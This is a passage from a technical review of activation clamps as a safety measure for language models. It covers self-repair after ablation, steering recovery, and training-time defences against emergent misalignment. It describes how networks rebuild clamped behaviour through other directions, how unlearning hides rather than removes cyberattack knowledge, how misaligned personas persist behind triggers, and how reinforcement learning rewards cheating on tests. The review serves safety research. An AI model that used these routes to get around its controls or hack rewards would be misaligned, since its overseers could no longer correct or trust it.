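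In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that dropout isn't necessary for this compensation. They tested Chinchilla 7B, a language model trained without dropout, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a player is known for. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original top word.

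"The Hydra Effect" reports that when an attention layer supporting the model's top word was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top word's logit, also lowered it less. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit for ablations in the middle of the network. The response was roughly proportional to the contribution removed. For ablations at layer 23 of 32, a linear fit explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of the response came from the MLP layers.

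### Normalisation and erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda extended earlier work from whole layers to single attention heads, and from narrow tasks to ordinary text. In several model families, they found that the rest of the network compensated when many of the later-layer heads were removed individually. The compensation was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the removed head's contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token.

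Part of the effect comes from the rescaling before the final logits. A head's output usually points partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The network then divides by a smaller length, which amplifies everything that remains. If S is the length before the ablation and S′ the length after it, and no later component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct contribution.

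If a logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in length makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat this figure as rough because such percentages are hard to average. A ceiling on a positive projection also shortens the stream, so it should have some of the same effect. A floor that raises a positive projection lengthens the stream and slightly weakens everything else.

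Another part of the compensation comes from erasure neurons, which partly cancel a head's output. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron, which responds to the head's output, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. The last MLP layer of Llama 7B has 11,008 neurons, but on over 40% of the tokens tested, the most responsive one alone restored at least 10% of a removed head's contribution. Which neurons respond depends on the text. In a test on the small model Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

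Attention heads can work in the same way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studied a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the score of a word if earlier layers already predict it and it appears earlier in the text. If an ablation removes the component that was promoting the word, the head stops suppressing it. The paper found that copy suppression explains 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task.

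### Every ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has one. Earlier studies deleted a component and recorded which others changed. Measuring only before and after the deletion cannot show whether a later component switched on when the signal disappeared or had been responding in proportion to it all along, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in steps.

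Researchers had Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B judge whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the right verdict's lead over the wrong one.

If a is the core neuron's value on one prompt and a′ its value on the paired prompt, then setting the neuron to any value v gives a dose of

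λ(v) = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2.

A dose of 1 is the neuron's natural value, and a dose of −1 is the value it would take on the opposite statement. A dose of 0 is the midpoint between them, which carries no information about the verdict. The same fixed value can be a different dose on different prompts. For example, if a neuron's natural value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one paired with it, fixing the neuron at 6 is a dose of 1 on the true statement and −1 on the false one.

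| Operation | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Set to 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Set to 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Ceiling of 5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Setting the neuron to 0 more than reverses its signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one, although it appears to remove the signal. The ceiling halves the signal on the true statement and has no effect on the false one, where the activation does not exceed it.

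Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later units responded. They chose neurons and other fixed directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. At each dose, they replaced one unit's value with the value it takes on the paired prompt at the same dose, and recorded how much of the right verdict's lead disappeared. This loss is the unit's contribution E, which is negative if the unit works against the right verdict. For doses between −1 and 1, they found that

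E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is the change in the contribution per unit of dose. Each later unit has a single γ but separate values of "own" for true and false statements. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The ratio probably doesn't hold for the network as a whole, since the researchers selected units by the words they affect. One counterweight in Gemma has an "own" value of −0.33 on true statements and a γ of −0.73. The line gives these contributions:

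| Dose on the core | Contribution of the counterweight |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.06 |
| 0.5 | −0.70 |
| 0 | −0.33 |
| −1 | 0.40 |

In the intact network, this neuron reduces the correct verdict's lead by about one logit. When the core's signal is removed, the neuron still reduces the lead, but by only a third of a logit. A researcher running a deletion study would record this change as a gain of 0.73 and might call the neuron a backup.

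To test the law, the researchers fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran new doses of 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions missed by a median of 9% of each unit's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. The new doses lie between the fitted ones, so many smooth curves would also have predicted them well. A quadratic through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error, which shows that the response is close to a straight line but measurably curved.

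The weights provide some further evidence that the connection exists before any ablation. The size of a unit's slope correlated at 0.73 with how well the unit's input weights line up with the core's output, which can be measured without running the model. But the same measure predicts a unit's contribution in the intact network about equally well, so it isn't specific to compensation. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the audited response, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments.

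### Released opposition or gradual backup

The nearly straight lines suggest that other components oppose the core's signal all the time, in proportion to its strength. If a backup switched on when the core failed, its extra contribution would be zero at first, then jump at some dose. Weakening the core's signal also weakens the opposition to it, which looks like repair, but no component has to detect damage or take over a task. Erasure neurons and copy suppression fit this account well.

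Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the name task in GPT-2 Small, using two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, all with negative slopes. Five of the seven were backup name movers. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next steepest. One of the three heads that did not follow the law had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers added the copy-suppression head to the core.

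I don't think a negative slope is enough to show that a head was opposing the right answer. The law can also be written as

E(λ) = (own + γ) − γ(1 − λ).

The first term is the contribution in the intact network, and the second grows in proportion to the lost signal when γ is negative. The effect is naturally described as "released opposition" if the first term is negative, as for the Gemma neuron. If the first term is positive, the same line can equally well be described as "a backup that steps in gradually". Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup heads together already supported the right name in the intact network and that their response grew as more name movers were removed, which fits a gradual backup. The two studies measured contributions differently, so they may not agree on every head.

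Both descriptions predict that the rest of the network compensates in proportion to the amount the clamp removes, so the choice between them makes no practical difference for a clamp. A backup that switches on at a threshold would not compensate proportionally.

### What a partial clamp would lose

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a signal adds 1.0 to a score per unit of dose, and the network units opposing it together subtract 0.4 per unit of dose. Clamping the dose from 1.0 to 0.5 reduces the signal's contribution by 0.5, but the opposing units then subtract 0.2 less, so the score falls by only 0.3. The last column shows the alternative, a backup that adds 0.4 only once the dose falls below 0.25.

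| Dose after the clamp | Removed | Released | Net loss under the dose law | Net loss with a threshold backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (does not bind) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Under the dose law, compensation offsets 40% of the clamp's effect, however tight the clamp is. A designer who wants the score to fall by 0.5 must therefore lower the dose by 0.83. With a threshold backup, a light clamp would have its full effect, and tightening it from 0.5 to 0 would add little. Deleting the signal completely lowers the score by 0.6 in both cases, so a designer can't use that experiment to determine which one applies.

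The designer may also want to keep the opposition. If a clamp weakens a signal that promotes harmful answers, the components that normally counteract this signal will weaken too. A floor strengthens the opposing components instead. Raising a desired signal from a dose of 0.2 to 1 adds 0.8 directly, but the opposing units subtract 0.32.

The calculation assumes that the slopes can be added. The contributions Ahmad and colleagues measured include each unit's influence through later units, so adding the contributions of units that feed into each other would count some effects twice.

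The evidence for the law comes only from one true/false task, read at a single token, and the smaller test on GPT-2 Small. The law also holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Below −1, the response flattens out and the network compensates less than the law predicts. The experiments did not include doses above 1, where the signal is stronger than normal for the prompt, but a ceiling set just outside the normal range would act mainly on such signals.

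### Compensation in larger models

The share that a network restores may also depend on its size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the name task again to compare six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They removed or weakened heads that copy the right name until the heads' direct contribution had fallen by about 0.8 logits. They then split the compensation into weaker suppression, larger contributions from all other components, and rescaling.

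| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the right name's lead | Share restored | Fall with the main responding heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

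The three smallest models restored slightly more than they had lost, so the right name's lead grew. A clamp that weakened this signal in one of them might therefore increase that lead instead of reducing it. The two largest models restored only about a third of what they had lost, partly because they have less suppression to release. The copy-suppression heads reduce the right name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest.

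Suppression is only part of the explanation. In the 1-billion-parameter model, almost all the compensation came from other attention heads, and a single head supplied most of it. Freezing the responding heads increased the loss in every model, so the largest models still have protective responses. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changes in opposite directions may partly cancel out in those models, but they did not test this.

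They also tested damage that leaves the heads working. Rounding the weights of ten heads in the smallest model to 4 bits, with deliberately poor settings, reduced those heads' direct contribution by 1.70 logits, but the right name's lead fell by only 0.54. In a separate comparison with better rounding, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest. Rounding is more like a clamp than deletion is, since it weakens the signal without removing it. If the pattern holds for other behaviours, a clamp tuned on a small model would have a stronger effect on a large one. The evidence for this is weak, because the test covered only one sentence type in models of up to 12 billion parameters.

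### Recovery while the model writes

Besides compensating inside the network before it produces the next word, a language model can write something wrong and then correct it in the text that follows. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied this with five models and 38 requests for an explanation, such as how to calculate a probability. While a model answered, they strengthened a sparse-autoencoder feature unrelated to the request on every token, by an amount set so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

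When steered, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped and started its answer again. In one answer about probability, with a feature for body positions switched on, it wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation. It restarted in 7.4% of steered answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models did so in under 1%. None of 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. The count excludes answers in which a model drifted back to the topic without explicitly restarting.

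Gupta and colleagues found the opposite pattern with size, but the two studies measured different things. A larger model may repair less of a lost signal inside the network and still be better at correcting its own text. With only five models from two families, McKenzie and colleagues could not separate the effect of size from the effects of design and training.

Two control experiments help explain the recovery. In the first, researchers gave the same model, without steering, the opening of an off-topic answer. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched test. Its corrections succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 50% under steering. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, without the model detecting the change in its hidden state, and steering mainly makes the correction harder.

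The second control tested why the model stays on topic after a restart even though the steering continues. The model may simply be continuing the on-topic text it has just written. The researchers scored the relevance of three kinds of steered text, using 447 successful recoveries.

| Text scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steered answer with no opening supplied | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of an on-topic opening | 30.4 |
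| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

The supplied openings were as long as the model's corrected text but produced less than half of the improvement. Something besides length seems to help, perhaps the correction's wording or an internal response. However, some of the gap may be a selection effect, because the recoveries were included in the sample because the model had improved, while the continuations were new runs without that selection.

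McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in the recovery by comparing answers matched to their questions with answers shuffled between questions. They found 26 features whose strength differed. Zeroing all 26 during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random features with similar activity produced no reduction. On 20 new requests, zeroing the 26 features cut recoveries by 30% to 45%. These features therefore contribute to the recovery, but most recoveries still occur without them. About half of the features were stronger on off-topic text and half were weaker, so it is hard to see them as a single error detector.

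Recovery also depends on the prompt. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track when it went off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its corrections succeeded no more often than before.

A clamp that returns an abnormal state to its usual range should give a model less to correct than a feature forced on at every token, because the resulting text will usually fit the conversation. The risk of correction is greater when the prompt calls for the behaviour that the clamp suppresses. If a user has asked for a villain and the clamp produces a helpful assistant, the model could treat the assistant's reply as the mistake. McKenzie and colleagues note that a model cannot distinguish a beneficial intervention from a hostile one. Their first control suggests that corrections succeed more often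 without interference, so a model may also be able to correct itself on tokens where the clamp does not bind.

### Measuring compensation under a clamp

The studies above delete, weaken, reverse or add a signal. No published study appears to have measured how other components respond to a clamp that binds on only some tokens. Lu and colleagues and Meek and colleagues used such clamps, but measured the resulting behaviour, not the contributions of later components. *Stories in Space* (2026) comes somewhat closer because it probed a steered model at several depths. The effect of steering at one layer faded within a few layers and did not change behaviour, while the effect of steering over a range of layers lasted to the output. The paper attributes the fading to self-repair, but the probes do not show which components removed the effect. It might also have moved to a direction that the later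 probes did not measure.

The methods of Gupta and colleagues could be adapted to settle the question:

1. Choose a score for the behaviour, such as the logit of a word that begins a refusal minus the logit of one that begins compliance.
2. Run the network on a fixed text without the clamp and record the output of every component after the clamped layer.
3. Run the same text with the clamp, and record on each token how much the clamp changes the projection and how much the score changes.
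4. Run it again with the clamp on and all later components frozen at their recorded outputs. The difference between the scores in steps 3 and 4 is the total response of the later components on that token.
5. Repeat the test with several thresholds, and with random directions in which the clamp makes changes of the same size.

Some later components relay the clamp's intended effect to the output, so part of the response in step 4 is not compensation. Freezing later components one group at a time would separate the responses that restore the old score from those that move it further away. The researchers would also need to sort the tokens into those before the clamp first binds, those on which it binds, and later ones on which it does not. The response must be zero before the clamp first binds, so any other result would indicate a software error. Later tokens on which the clamp does not bind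 may still show a response through the cached keys and values.

Plotting the compensation against the size of the clamp's change would then show which of the two columns of net losses in the earlier illustration applies. A straight line through zero would support the dose law, and the designer could allow for compensation that is a constant fraction of the change. A flat stretch followed by a jump would indicate a threshold backup, and the designer would need to know where the jump occurs.

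Knowing which components respond would also help. Gong and colleagues remove each candidate twice, once from the intact network and once after removing the main components, and rank the candidates by how much the effect of removing them grows. On the name task, this ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. The method could be adapted by applying a clamp instead of removing the main components. The ranking would probably have to be redone for each clamp, because removing other sets of heads that did similar damage did not reveal the same backups.

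Testing the clamped model on a fixed text can't show whether it recovers the suppressed behaviour in its own writing. To measure that, researchers would have to let the model write freely, count restarts and gradual returns to the behaviour, and compare the results with those from a clamp on a random direction that takes effect equally often.

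## Clamps applied during training

A network with fixed weights can offset a clamp only through components it already has. When a network trains under a clamp, the weight updates can create new ways to produce the behaviour the clamp limits.

### Where the learning pressure goes

Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. A hard clamp that binds on the projection onto v gives training no signal along v, so a gradient g from the layers above reaches the layers below as

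g − ⟨g, v⟩v.

For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8), a gradient of (3, 1) becomes (1.44, −1.08), so its second coordinate changes sign.

As an example, a toy network with two paths has output clip(a, −1, 1) + b and target 3. Both a and b start at 0, and gradient descent updates them with a learning rate of 0.1. The loss is half the squared difference between the output and the target.

| Step | a | b | Output |
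|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 1.80 | 2.80 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 1.99 | 2.99 |

Once a passes 1, its gradient is zero and it stops changing, while b keeps rising until it supplies the remaining 2. Without the clamp, each would have ended at 1.5. The clamp limits the first path as designed, but the output still reaches the target.

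A soft clamp changes this only a little. With tanh(a) instead of the clip, and small steps, a ends at about 1.25 and b at about 2.15. Programmers sometimes avoid a zero gradient by passing the gradient back as if the clamp weren't there, a trick called the straight-through estimator. That would cause windup during training. In the toy network, a and b would both rise to 2, the output would still be 3, and removing the clamp would raise the output to 4.

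Real networks can also overshoot without this trick, because the same weights compute the projection for many inputs. Suppose a = wx, and training on inputs with x = 1 brings w to 1. An input with x = 4 then gives a = 4. The clamp reduces a to 1, and that input produces no gradient to lower w.

### Three designs

Designers can train with a clamp and keep it in deployment. They can intervene on the hidden state during training and remove the intervention afterwards. They can also add a penalty to the training error whenever the hidden state leaves its range, without intervening on the state itself. The table gives the toy network's final values for these designs and for a clamp added only after training.

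| Change to the toy network | a | b | Output in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Clip a, after training only | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Clip a, in training and deployment | 1.01 | 2 | 3 |
| Clip a, in training only | 1.01 | 2 | 3.01 |
| Add 2 to a, in training only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Set a to 0, in training only | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Penalise a above 1, in training only | 1 | 2 | 3 |

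Only the late clamp and the added 2 reduce the final output. Given enough steps, training reaches the same end point however weak the penalty is, because b can meet the target without increasing the loss.

ReLU6 and the logit caps in Gemma 2 clamp values in both training and deployment, but for numerical purposes. No published study appears to have trained a language model with a clamp on a safety-related direction and then kept the clamp in deployment. The evidence comes from the other two designs, neither of which limits activations once the model is in use.

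### Interventions removed after training

Most of the experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning (further training) on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering against this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a difference of means, for example between a model's answers under an "evil" system prompt and its answers under a helpful one. The software adds a multiple of the evil vector to the hidden states during fine-tuning but not afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this helps keep the model from becoming evil because, with the vector added, the model no longer needs to shift in that direction to fit the data. In the toy network, adding 2 to the first path means the weights only have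 to learn the remaining 1.

Preventative steering adds the same vector whatever the state's projection, so it is not a clamp. It also has the opposite effect on learning, because it supplies during training what a clamp would withhold. The weights therefore learn less of it, whereas under a clamp they learn to produce it by another path.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on Qwen2.5 7B with four sets of subtly harmful training data. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o mini judged harmful, first on general questions and then on questions like those in the training data.

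| Training data | General: no defence | General: steered | Narrow: no defence | Narrow: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Emergent misalignment fell by 96.6% on average, and incoherent answers also became rarer. These are single runs, but the effect is far too large and consistent to be due to chance. On three of the four datasets, the model also learned much less of the narrow behaviour. The same happens in the toy network, where b falls from 1.5 to 0.5 along with a. This loss is harmless when the narrow behaviour is giving bad legal advice, but the model could also learn less of a legitimate task that partly depends on the same direction.

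Steering did not reduce performance on the two harmless tasks that Kaczér and colleagues tried with ordinary fine-tuning. On questions in Faroese, the steered model scored 48.8%, against 41.6% without steering. Steering did interfere with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it produces itself. Without steering, reinforcement learning raised the mathematics score of Qwen2.5 3B from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the evil vector added, the score was 66.0% at a strength of 1 and 38.3% at a strength of 5. One possible reason is that the model had to produce its own training answers while the vector was disturbing it, whereas ordinary fine-tuning supplies the answers.

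Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. During training, it sets the activations' projections onto directions for unwanted concepts to zero, whereas preventative steering adds a vector to the activations. The ablation is removed after training. It is equivalent to an interval clamp with both limits at 0, so the gradient loses its component along those directions on every token. A clamp set to a normal range removes that component only on tokens outside the range and leaves activations within it unchanged.

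In the toy network, setting a to 0 keeps a from learning, so b learns everything. This is the desired result if a stands for general malice and b for the narrow task, but the clamp fails if b can also come to express malice.

A further risk of removing an intervention after training is that the unwanted behaviour can still appear in some contexts. Researchers have documented this for prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour and is removed at test time. This is the same idea as preventative steering, with words in place of a vector. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that normally leads it to adopt Hitler's persona, and added the training prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, the persona was absent in nine of ten runs. With certain system prompts, it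 appeared in nearly 100% of answers in one evaluation, compared with 31% after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper presents this as an example of what can happen, not as a regular pattern.

Training had evidently stored the persona in the weights and tied it to a context. A vector might become a trigger in the same way if later text produced a similar hidden state. An easy test would be to add the vector again after training and measure how much of the behaviour returns.

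### Penalties for leaving the range

A penalty affects the hidden state only through the gradient. If the activation a starts at 2 in the toy network, a hard clamp at 1 blocks the gradient and leaves a at 2 indefinitely, while a penalty adds a gradient that pulls a back to 1. However, a penalty does not enforce the limit on inputs the training data did not cover.

The method in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes a fine-tuned model describe a behaviour hidden in it. It minimises

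L = L_CE + λ_A L_A + λ_S L_S.

L_CE is the usual error in predicting text. L_A pulls the hidden states towards a direction for the hidden behaviour. L_S is the floor, averaged over the chosen layers:

L_S = average of max(0, τ_ℓ − cos(h_ℓ, s_ℓ)),

where s_ℓ is the layer's direction for coherent English and τ_ℓ its minimum cosine. The floor is there because L_A can otherwise make the model perform the behaviour instead of describing it. For example, a model that switches to French after a secret token may answer a question about itself in French.

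On that model, 16.6% of 500 responses described the behaviour in clear English with the floor and 5.2% without it. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because moving the target for L_A to neighbouring settings changed the figure by more than the floor's apparent effect. In the same paper, with the floor still on, lowering the target from 0.20 to 0.15 cut the figure to 1.8%, and raising the target to 0.30 increased the figure to 35.2%. The evidence is better at a target of 0.5, where L_A pulls strongly. There, clear descriptions rose from 1.4% to 30.6% with the floor, and responses in French fell from 12 to 1.

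The paper also reports a run-time version, which steers the model along the behaviour direction and applies an actual floor clamp to the result. Its best setting produced a clear report for 8% of prompts, compared with 89% for the trained adapter. This gap does not establish that a floor works better in training, because the adapter had also practised continuing answers to questions about itself, and the comparison covers only one hidden behaviour.

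Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, give much stronger evidence about penalties and about how they fail. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They kept 20. During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text, and the training error includes

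λ · Σ max(0, z_k − z_k^base)²,

where z_k is the strength of feature k in the model in training and z_k^base its strength in the frozen copy. The sign is reversed for features that misalignment weakens. Each feature thus has a ceiling or a floor that moves from token to token with the original model's own value.

After a model was trained on bad financial advice, 40% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty on selected features during training reduced this to 21%. A strong penalty reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Across six kinds of bad training data, one penalty strength cut misalignment by 93%, with 2.7 percentage points more incoherence and a 4% relative loss on the narrow task. Penalising random features did not help.

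These results come from one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. The toy network behaves similarly if its second path learns ten times more slowly than its first. With the clamp on, its output is only 1.38 after 20 steps, which looks like success, but reaches 2.74 after 200.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested where the new route ran. Misalignment came back even when they froze the layers above the penalty, which the penalty's gradient never reaches. Replacing the state at layer 20 with the original model's state, on every token the model wrote, removed the misalignment completely. The signal was therefore passing through layer 20 in directions the penalty did not cover. A second search there found new features that affected the behaviour, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. This is the two-path network in a real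 model, except that both paths run through the same layer, so a designer cannot find the second one by looking elsewhere in the network.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Unlearning is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget how to carry out cyberattacks. They found that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

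The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, reports that some models in the study scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to pick one of four letters. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In a few models, restoring dozens of the approximately 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made suppressed answers rank first again.

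Some methods produced something like a backdoor, in which text about security disrupts the model's computation. Others let the answer form in the middle layers but suppress it near the output. In models from two of the methods, removing a single direction raised how often the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) similarly describes neurons that hide the target knowledge without erasing it. Hughes (2026) reports in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* that when Microsoft researchers changed the questions and prompts, models reproduced knowledge that standard tests had counted as forgotten.

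Many unlearning methods train on the model's output, so their failure is only indirect evidence about limits on hidden states. RMU provides more direct evidence because it trains the hidden states for hazardous text towards a meaningless target. According to *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, RMU works mainly by adding large amounts of junk to the residual stream, and removing it restores a significant part of the knowledge, but not all. The training met its internal target, but much of the knowledge stayed in the weights.

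A hard clamp could encourage this kind of hiding. Suppose the toy network has finished training with a at 1.01 and b at 2, and the target then drops to 0. Because a gets no gradient, it stays at 1.01, and b falls to −1 to cancel its contribution. The output is now correct, but a's contribution will reappear if someone removes or weakens b.

### Training with the clamp or adding it later

The argument for training with the clamp is that the network can adapt to it. Adding the clamp after training leaves the toy network half a unit short of its target, and training under the clamp recovers the full half unit. The designer wants this recovery if the lost half unit was an ordinary skill that happened to use the clamped direction. The later layers are also trained on clamped states, which may otherwise be unlike anything they received in training.

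If a clamp suppresses something that helps the network fit its training data, gradient descent restores it, whether it is a useful skill or the behaviour the clamp is meant to prevent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose a hard case, because their data consisted of bad advice and so kept reinforcing something close to the unwanted behaviour. Data without such examples should create much less pressure to rebuild it. Reinforcement learning is harder to make safe with a clamp. If the reward comes from passing tests, cheating on the tests earns it too, so even with the main direction for cheating clamped, training still favours cheating through other directions.

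If a clamp is added after training, the weights have not been trained to work around it. Its direction and threshold also match the network in use. After further training, the direction may no longer track the behaviour, and the projection onto it could stay within the limits while the behaviour returns. Fine-tuning a model that was clamped after training creates the same problem.

For safety, the late clamp is therefore the better default. If it reduces capability too much, briefly training the network with the clamp on, using only ordinary tasks, might recover some of the loss. The designer would then need to repeat the search for directions that affect the unwanted behaviour, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did, because testing only the old direction would miss any new one that produces the behaviour.

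## When a clamp preserves capability

How much a clamp reduces capability depends on how often it binds on ordinary inputs, how far it moves the state when it does, and how sensitive the output is to that move. For small moves, the expected capability loss is roughly the product of these three factors. A clamp can preserve capability because any one of them is close to zero, and knowing which one helps predict where the clamp will cause larger losses.

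### How often and how far

Suppose the projection on ordinary tokens follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the floor is at μ + zσ. The floor binds on a share Φ(z) of the tokens. Averaged over all tokens, the shift follows the earlier formula for ReAct's ceiling, turned round for a floor:

expected shift = σ[φ(z) + zΦ(z)],

where φ is again the bell curve's density. A ceiling z standard deviations above the mean costs the same as a floor z below it.

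| Floor, z | Tokens on which it binds | Average shift, all tokens | Average shift when it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.0004σ | 0.28σ |
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.008σ | 0.37σ |
| −1 | 16% | 0.08σ | 0.53σ |
| 0 | 50% | 0.40σ | 0.80σ |
| 1 | 84% | 1.08σ | 1.29σ |

Raising the floor from −2 to 0 multiplies the average shift by 47, mostly because the clamp binds 22 times as often. The typical shift on a token where it binds only doubles.

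Lu and colleagues set their floor close to the average for ordinary replies, near the row for z = 0. At that level, the clamp would have acted on roughly half of all ordinary tokens, so rare clamping can't explain why benchmark scores barely changed. The changes must have been small relative to the full activation, or must have had little effect on the output.

A clamp that binds on few tokens can still bind at least once in most replies. With a floor at z = −2, it binds on about seven tokens in a 300-token reply, and if tokens were independent, it would bind at least once in 99.9% of such replies. Keeping it from binding in 99% of them would take a floor near z = −4. Real tokens are not independent, and low projections probably cluster in certain replies, so the clamp would bind in fewer replies than these figures suggest. The rate per reply matters because a benchmark score can't fall by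 more than the share of items on which the clamp binds. If it never binds on a prompt or its reply, the network computes exactly what it would have computed without the clamp.

### How sensitive the output is

The effect of a 0.8σ shift depends on its size relative to the length of the state, because the next layer receives only a rescaled copy of the state. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) gives a rough scale. Liu added growing multiples of a single neuron's output vector to the residual stream and recorded when the text degenerated into repetition or scrambled words. In Qwen and Llama models, this happened when the added vector was about 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the state. In Gemma, it happened at only 0.31 times the length, which Liu links to Gemma's states lying almost along a single direction.

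A clamp near the normal range changes activations far less. For example, if a state has length 100 and σ is 3 (invented but plausible numbers), a floor at the mean moves each token that falls below it by 2.4 on average, or 2.4% of its length. If eight clamped layers each added this much, the total would be 19%, which is no longer negligible for a model like Gemma.

A push can also leave text fluent but wrong. Liu found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that turns addition into multiplication, and one in Qwen3.5 2B that makes the model answer every simple sum with "mathematically impossible". Such switches began when the push was roughly a third of the state's length, although the Qwen neuron needed about three quarters. These thresholds come from a curated set of neurons, so they are not typical of random directions, but a designer who picks a direction for its effect on behaviour isn't picking at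 random either.

Running the clamped model is a safer way to measure sensitivity than estimating it from the gradient, which takes less compute but measures only how the output responds to a very small change. The neurons that controlled behaviour in Liu's work had gradients near zero, because they push the state in a direction that has little immediate effect on the output but that later layers amplify. In one test, comparing neurons' activations on contrasting prompts recovered all four controlling neurons, whereas a gradient ranking with the same amount of compute recovered none.

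### Massive activations

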